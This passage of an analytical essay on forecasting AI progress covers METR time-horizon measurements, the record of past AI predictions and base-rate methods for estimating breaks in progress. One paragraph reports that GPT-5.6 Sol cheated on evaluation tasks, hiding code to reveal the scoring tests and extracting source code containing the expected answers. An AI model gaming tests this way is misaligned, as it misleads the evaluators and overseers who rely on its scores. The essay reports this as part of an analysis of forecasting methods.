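Their prediction of a plateau after July is harder to check, because METR has published no reliable figure on the old suite since May. In November, METR released an update with new and longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against an early plateau, though a few months is a short time in which to detect one.

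The two-part model could be consistent with many more years of growth, because Ge and colleagues allow that another breakthrough could start a third S-curve. They conclude that a forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which forecasters can judge only from knowledge of the field. Similarly, if METR's exponential trend has lasted because new methods arrived as old ones stopped producing gains, anyone who extends it is assuming that more new methods will arrive.

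### Whether equal steps are equally hard

Both sides of this dispute accept METR's time horizons as measured. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

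Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks. Their models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did, by all 12 of their measures. The largest changes were for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era.

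This could undermine the case for a break in 2024. Leading models crossed the flat part of the scale between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have grown quickly while the models improved at an ordinary pace. But growth remained fast above 30 minutes. In METR's January table, the horizon rises from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It doubled about every 113 days over that period, still much faster than the long-run rate.

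Nguyen and Fithian give a second reason to think the acceleration was real. Their method also scores each AI system's ability based on how hard its tasks were for AI, not directly on how long they took people. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on software tasks well, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task a system can do. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows how difficulty increases with length beyond the longest existing tasks, where the relation could become flat again or much steeper.

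### Where the measurements run out

By early 2026 the leading models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and people had completed only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so METR estimated the length of the rest. METR's March note suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length has been overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none.

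Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon depended heavily on a few tasks. It was 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. The model had done especially well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

The shape of the fitted curve also meant that better performance on easy tasks could shorten a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks.

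In June 2026 the method failed almost completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. Counting each attempt to cheat as a failure, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

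The first and last figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge one model, but a forecaster cannot use the judgement to test whether the trend has continued, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it.

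METR's November update extends the range with tasks that should take people far longer. It also adds open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results.

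The difference probably arises because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The 2024 break in the trend may therefore have been largest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. If so, forecasters who rely on benchmarks will overestimate how much it affected other tasks.

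### Work inside the laboratories

The technology writer Ramez Naam made a version of this argument in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026, using data from AI companies. OpenAI and Google had published how often their AI systems succeeded at real tasks their researchers gave them. Naam calculates that the systems succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

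Much of this gap comes from how people define the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that tenfold difference leaves OpenAI's figure about 3.3 times too short, which is less than two doublings. If AI improved at real work as quickly as it does on benchmarks, its performance on real work would lag by about seven months.

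METR's findings explain some of the rest. It chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its 80% horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the limits of the measure that they are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. According to the March note, other reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models, which would widen Naam's gap.

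More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, he writes, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If this continues, the lag will become years rather than months. But the data may be skewed because researchers choose which tasks to give AI systems, and may pick harder ones as the systems improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length could then stay the same even as the systems got better.

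Others see an acceleration in the same period. METR's November investigation of Anthropic found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that outsiders miss this because they see only released models. He accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up, Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation.

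This does not refute Naam, because Anthropic's index combines benchmark scores, while his figures come from daily work. Progress on benchmarks could be speeding up while success on real tasks improves slowly. Testing whether reasoning models also changed the trend in real work would require figures from before September 2024, but OpenAI's first published monthly series starts in January 2026.

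## How past AI forecasts fared when the technology changed

Reasoning models are only the latest change AI forecasters have had to cope with. People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and since 2021 several organisations have collected forecasts precise enough to score. The best-known early forecasters greatly overestimated progress, while most recent ones underestimated it.

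### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, give or take a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these predictions to their original sources, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

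He also found that later writers exaggerate it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying so. The famous optimists were also a poor guide to the views of the field as a whole. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

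*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing.

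Because the experts disagreed, most of them must have been wrong. The similar patterns are weaker evidence, since two weather forecasters can both predict rain on a third of days even if only one picks the right days. The predictions were also far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

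Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for the poor record. Experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but people who predict human-level AI don't find out for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes work and money, from progress by insight, which takes new ideas. People can predict progress by grind reasonably well, but many predictors assumed that AI needed only faster computers, without showing that it needed no new ideas.

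### Contests on benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or so. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years.

The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition maths problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They slightly underestimated progress in recognising videos and overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

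The prize money was small, and the platform limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, the team with strong records, for a separate forecast without those limits. AI's actual score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Almost all the forecasting error on the MATH benchmark came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

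Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

He had also listed the changes he expected to raise scores on MATH, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompts. He thought they could easily add 14 points. The score rose by about 19, and most of the changes he listed contributed, although he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

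This shows that a forecaster can correct a bias within a year, but the evidence covers only two questions. In August 2021, researchers had not yet shown how much language models gain from writing out their steps, so forecasters had to anticipate a change of method to predict the 2022 results. By July 2022, all the methods on Steinhardt's list were public. His success is therefore evidence that people can forecast gains from known methods, which is easier than anticipating new ones.

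### The tournament and the Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Of those questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities the participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

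| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But the same advances in language models raised all four results, so together they are not much more informative than one. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance of all four would be no higher than the smallest probability in each column, and the results would favour the experts by less than four to one.

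The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Correcting for pessimism about all technologies would have made these forecasts worse.

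Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a rule that predicts no change or a rule that extends the current trend. This result only weakly supports extending trends in AI, because the rules benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and about rare events that did not happen.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also bet on the Olympiad. Christiano expects a fairly gradual take-off, while Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects an abrupt one. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their views implied different odds. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

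AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Christiano had given this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. Had the systems failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky somewhat more on questions like this one. The result is much weaker evidence about take-off, because progress towards gold was not especially abrupt. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, although they took longer than the contestants were allowed. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the systems that reached gold level in 2025 did not solve it.

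### Forecasts made after o1-preview

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the AI Digest. They already knew about reasoning models, and some answered after OpenAI had announced o3. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

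The forecasters did worse on questions about the wider world than on benchmarks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double their median forecast of $16 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their good results on benchmarks therefore don't show that forecasters in general had adjusted.

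The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, begun in 2025, suggests that many had not. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Most panellists expected AI systems to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but the leading systems reached it in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

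Todd is a member of the panel and made some of the same mistakes. In the summer of 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average, but the best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard version by 2030.

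Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may take years to validate the solution, but Todd points out that AI systems had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

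Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself, so his article is weaker evidence than a forecasting tournament with fixed rules. But he reports his errors in detail and includes forecasts that proved correct. For example, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

Even forecasters who had followed the acceleration closely could underestimate it. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, forecast how much the 50% time horizon on software tasks would grow that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

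### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction, describing faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that events overall moved at about 65% of the speed its scenario had described. The project later raised this estimate to about 75%, and Todd, citing a further update, gives 70% to 90%.

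AI 2027 overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated AI companies' revenue. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

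The overall figure for the pace also depends on the averaging method. Weighting all 15 quantitative predictions equally, seven of which concerned computing power, gives 75%. The authors preferred to average within each subject first, which gives about 65%. The grade for coding time horizons depends on the version of the forecast used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error.

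It is also unclear what the grade measures, because a scenario gives one course of events and no probabilities. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they aimed to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely course of events, which can come earlier than their median. Progress 25% to 35% slower than the scenario is a small error for a forecast of this kind, but the grades so far cover only the period before take-off. If the 65% pace continued, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

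### Direction, rate and missing questions

Most of these forecasters correctly predicted that scores and revenue would rise, but the increases came faster or slower than they expected. This kind of error is often easy to fix, because the forecaster can keep the same account of events and change how fast they happen.

Forecasts less often get the direction of a change wrong, but these errors do more damage to the account behind the forecast. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and outside experts expected even more, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives another example from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three major predictions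 as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

Other forecasts did not cover what later mattered. Steinhardt's 2021 contest had four benchmarks and two questions about computing power. It had no question on whether an AI system could complete a software task that takes a person several hours, which is now one of the main ways to measure progress. *AI 2027* likewise made no predictions for most of the benchmarks its authors now consider important, because those benchmarks did not exist in April 2025. A question can also become impossible to resolve. The 2025 survey included one on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category and the organisers had to void the question.

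Forecasting scores such as the Brier score, which averages squared errors over the questions asked, don't count failures to foresee events that no question covered. A forecaster could therefore get an excellent score over a decade without foreseeing that decade's most important development.

### Whether forecasters could have corrected their bias

Repeated surprises have led some people to conclude that nobody can forecast AI. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It concludes that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive.

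The conclusion may be true, but errors in one direction are poor evidence for it. If progress were unpredictable, good forecasters would underestimate it about as often as they overestimated it. A consistent error can be corrected once it is known. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance today, and on average expects to give it 40% next year, should move to 40% now. A long run of revisions in one direction would mean that forecasters were reacting too slowly to evidence they already had. The Metaculus figures contain only two revisions, though, and both came when language models were improving quickly. Revisions also go the other way, as when *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025.

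Todd identifies two mistakes behind his forecasts of slow progress. One was about benchmark scores, which tend to follow an S-curve. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of success (from 1:49 to 1:24 and from 1:9 to 1:4), while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter. The evidence available at the time was enough to avoid this mistake.

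His other mistake is less clearly a bias. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, and these forecasts were too low. But if both trends were about equally likely, a forecast in the middle was reasonable, even though it would be wrong whichever trend continued.

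The choice of questions exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Organisers choose benchmarks on which AI still does badly, because there is nothing left to forecast once scores reach the maximum, and companies then work to raise their scores on the best-known ones. Public concern about AI and models' robustness to misleading images, which companies had less reason to pursue, rose more slowly than forecasters expected. Revenue is the main exception, since companies pursue it hard and forecasters still underestimated it.

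Successful forecasts are also subject to selection bias. In 2021 Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a blog post, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Among his errors, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. Readers remember this post partly because it came true, and nobody has a full list of the scenarios that other people wrote that year. *AI 2027* is a better test of his forecasting ability because people were paying attention to it before they knew the outcome.

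The leaders of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months has usually taken six to 18, and calls this only a little too optimistic. The error is small on a short forecast, but at the upper end of that range it is a factor of three, which would turn a five-year forecast into 15 years. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be a harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

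Forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead had a correctable bias. Steinhardt corrected for it in 2022, and Todd, who had done so by the end of 2025, says his forecasts then improved. But both adjusted after seeing the new rate of progress, and a correction works only while the bias lasts. According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers learned from the failures of the 1960s to guard against excessive optimism. Anyone who still applied that lesson in 2021 by moving every date later would have made their forecasts for the next five years even worse.

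## Estimating the chance of a break from earlier breaks

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a break in technological progress from how often breaks have happened before. Seismologists use a similar method for earthquakes. They cannot say when the next large one will strike a city, but they can count past ones and estimate the chance of another in the next thirty years. The forecasters accept that nobody foresaw the past breaks, but assume that breaks happen at a rate they can estimate from the record. If this works, a forecast can allow for an unforeseen change without describing it.

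### Counting breaks in AI progress

The simplest method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s out of n equal periods, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next period as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers come from a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at the data, the forecaster treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The rule also assumes that the true rate never changes.

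Suppose a forecaster divides the last ten years into 20 half-years and counts two breaks, GPT-3 in 2020 and reasoning models in 2024. The chance of a break in the next half-year is then 3/22, or about 14%. For the next two years, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each half-year passes without a break. Each quiet period slightly raises the chance that the next one will be quiet too:

(19/22) × (20/23) × (21/24) × (22/25) ≈ 0.58

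That leaves about a 42% chance of at least one break. Using months instead of half-years changes this estimate by less than half a percentage point, while choosing different past cases changes it much more.

| Past cases | Breaks counted | Next half-year | Next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, last ten years | 2 in 20 half-years | 14% | 42% |
| AI, last five years | 1 in 10 half-years | 17% | 48% |
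| AI, last ten years, leaving out GPT-3 | 1 in 20 half-years | 9% | 30% |
| AI since 1956, if a historian counts four breaks | 4 in 140 half-years | 4% | 13% |

Every event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the data do not show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This advice is hard to follow for AI, because the narrow classes contain only one or two breaks and the broad ones contain events that have little in common with AI research.

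### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used the broadest class, changes in the growth rate of the whole human economy. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divided two million years of estimated world output into periods with a constant growth rate, which he called growth modes. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. He also included an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, in which maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years.

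Each mode was therefore about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed that the next change of mode would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

The close agreement between these three figures is misleading, because Hanson fitted a second model to the same data almost equally well. This model adds several exponential curves together and needs an extra growth mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. Whether the next economy is predicted to double in weeks or years therefore depends on how one describes the Industrial Revolution.

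The date of the next change is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson revised the paper. Counting doublings in another way gave 2067 or 2075. He later restated the forecast more loosely in *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, saying that within a century or so the economy would start doubling every month or faster.

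Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. This is a respectable result, but industry was already well established by 1900, so the test shows only that the models could follow a transition after it had begun.

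The years since 2000 provide another test. Hanson's preferred model treated the world as still moving from farming to industry, so growth should have kept speeding up. The model's parameters imply that output should have doubled in about 13 years, but according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the doubling took until 2019.

Other people find different breaks in economic history, or none. Open Philanthropy's analysis describes growth as super-exponential, meaning that the economy doubled faster, on average, as it grew larger. If the acceleration was continuous, there were no separate modes to count. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that extending this pattern gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he warns against relying on it much. Such curves have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted one to world population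 that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within a decade.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found much smaller breaks. It argues that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, Philippon suggests treating such breaks as random events with a 0.5% to 1% chance each year. That implies a 1% to 2% chance of a break in the next two years, compared with 42% from the count of AI breaks. The figures differ partly because they concern different events. Reasoning models have not visibly changed the growth rate of the world economy, so neither Philippon nor Hanson would have counted them.

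### Jumps in technology trends

Individual technologies provide more cases than the world economy does. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to how fast chess programs improved.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years and large if at least a hundred. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to count the jump as a real departure from it.

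The researchers found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and clear departures from the trend, all from ten events. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. However, chess programs had no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

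About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained a large, clear discontinuity. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common such discontinuities are. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The survey's guess is that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and clear, or 8% of the technologies.

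These percentages cover each trend's whole history, which in some cases is centuries long. The average trend in AI Impacts' collection had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear discontinuity. Over two years that is 0.2%, about 1/200 of the chance estimated from the count of AI breaks.

But this low figure is little guide to the chance of breaks like the one in 2024. If the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden increase of about 145,000-fold. On Ho and colleagues' figures, any jump from reasoning models may have been worth only about five months of earlier progress. The larger change was in the slope. AI Impacts did not count changes of slope as discontinuities, though it recorded several alongside its jumps. After the invention of the printing press, for example, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from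 104 years to 43.

Some of the jumps also depend on the curve a researcher expects progress to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 substantial discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one assumes linear or exponential progress, but none if one assumes hyperbolic growth.

AI Impacts applied this work to AI in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It considered the default chance of a particular discontinuity quite low, and found the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". That is reasonable if the question is whether AI will make decades of progress at once. But some forecasts would be wrong if the rate of progress only doubled. Those forecasters need a count of smaller breaks, and nobody has collected one across many technologies.

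### Treating AGI itself as the break

A forecaster can also skip the intermediate breaks and ask how often people achieve something comparable to AGI. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2021, did this while deliberately ignoring how good AI systems were. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers the field has, how much computing power it uses, and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

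Laplace's rule needs changes before it can answer this question. It gives an untried event a 50% chance in the first period, which would have meant even odds of AGI in 1956. The full report, also from Open Philanthropy, replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that the forecaster chooses. The forecaster also chooses when research began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should change the estimate. In the simplest case, where each year is a trial, the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure is

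m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

where p is the first-trial probability. With 65 years of failure by the end of 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, Laplace's p of 1/2 gives about 20%. A p of 1/100 gives 9%, 1/300 gives 4%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

The choice of p therefore matters more than all 65 years of evidence, and Davidson based it on four reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. He thought such a goal had at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which implies at least 1% for AGI by 2036. Because he counted only two technological transformations of work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, he inferred an upper limit of 9% from that class. Other exciting technologies that researchers are working towards suggested the same limit. Famous mathematical conjectures, the class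 he trusted least, gave 6%.

He settled on 4%, then adjusted for the rapid growth of AI research. Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raised the estimate to 8%, and counting computation raised it to 15%. After averaging these approaches and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Davidson called his choice of reference classes highly subjective, and reviewers proposed very different ones. One suggestion was ancient ambitions that are extremely hard to achieve, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of his framework, objected that no event was clearly the "first trial" at AGI, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability. This is a fair criticism of the model's realism, but anyone who argues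 that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for decades also needs some view of how likely they were to succeed at the start.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the result to judge how much evidence it should take to convince someone that AGI might come within decades. He concluded that a prior probability of 8% for AGI by 2036 did not set an enormous burden of proof.

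Davidson's number has become a poor forecast because it leaves out evidence of AI progress. If p is 1/300 and nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. The calculation treats the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, although AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and took over much of the programming at leading laboratories. Counting computation instead of years would offset some of the fall, but the isolated forecaster would still know nothing about these achievements.

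### The dispute over past growth as a guide

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these methods in blog posts in 2008, which they later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve those same tools and plans to keep going until it can take over the world. He observed that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

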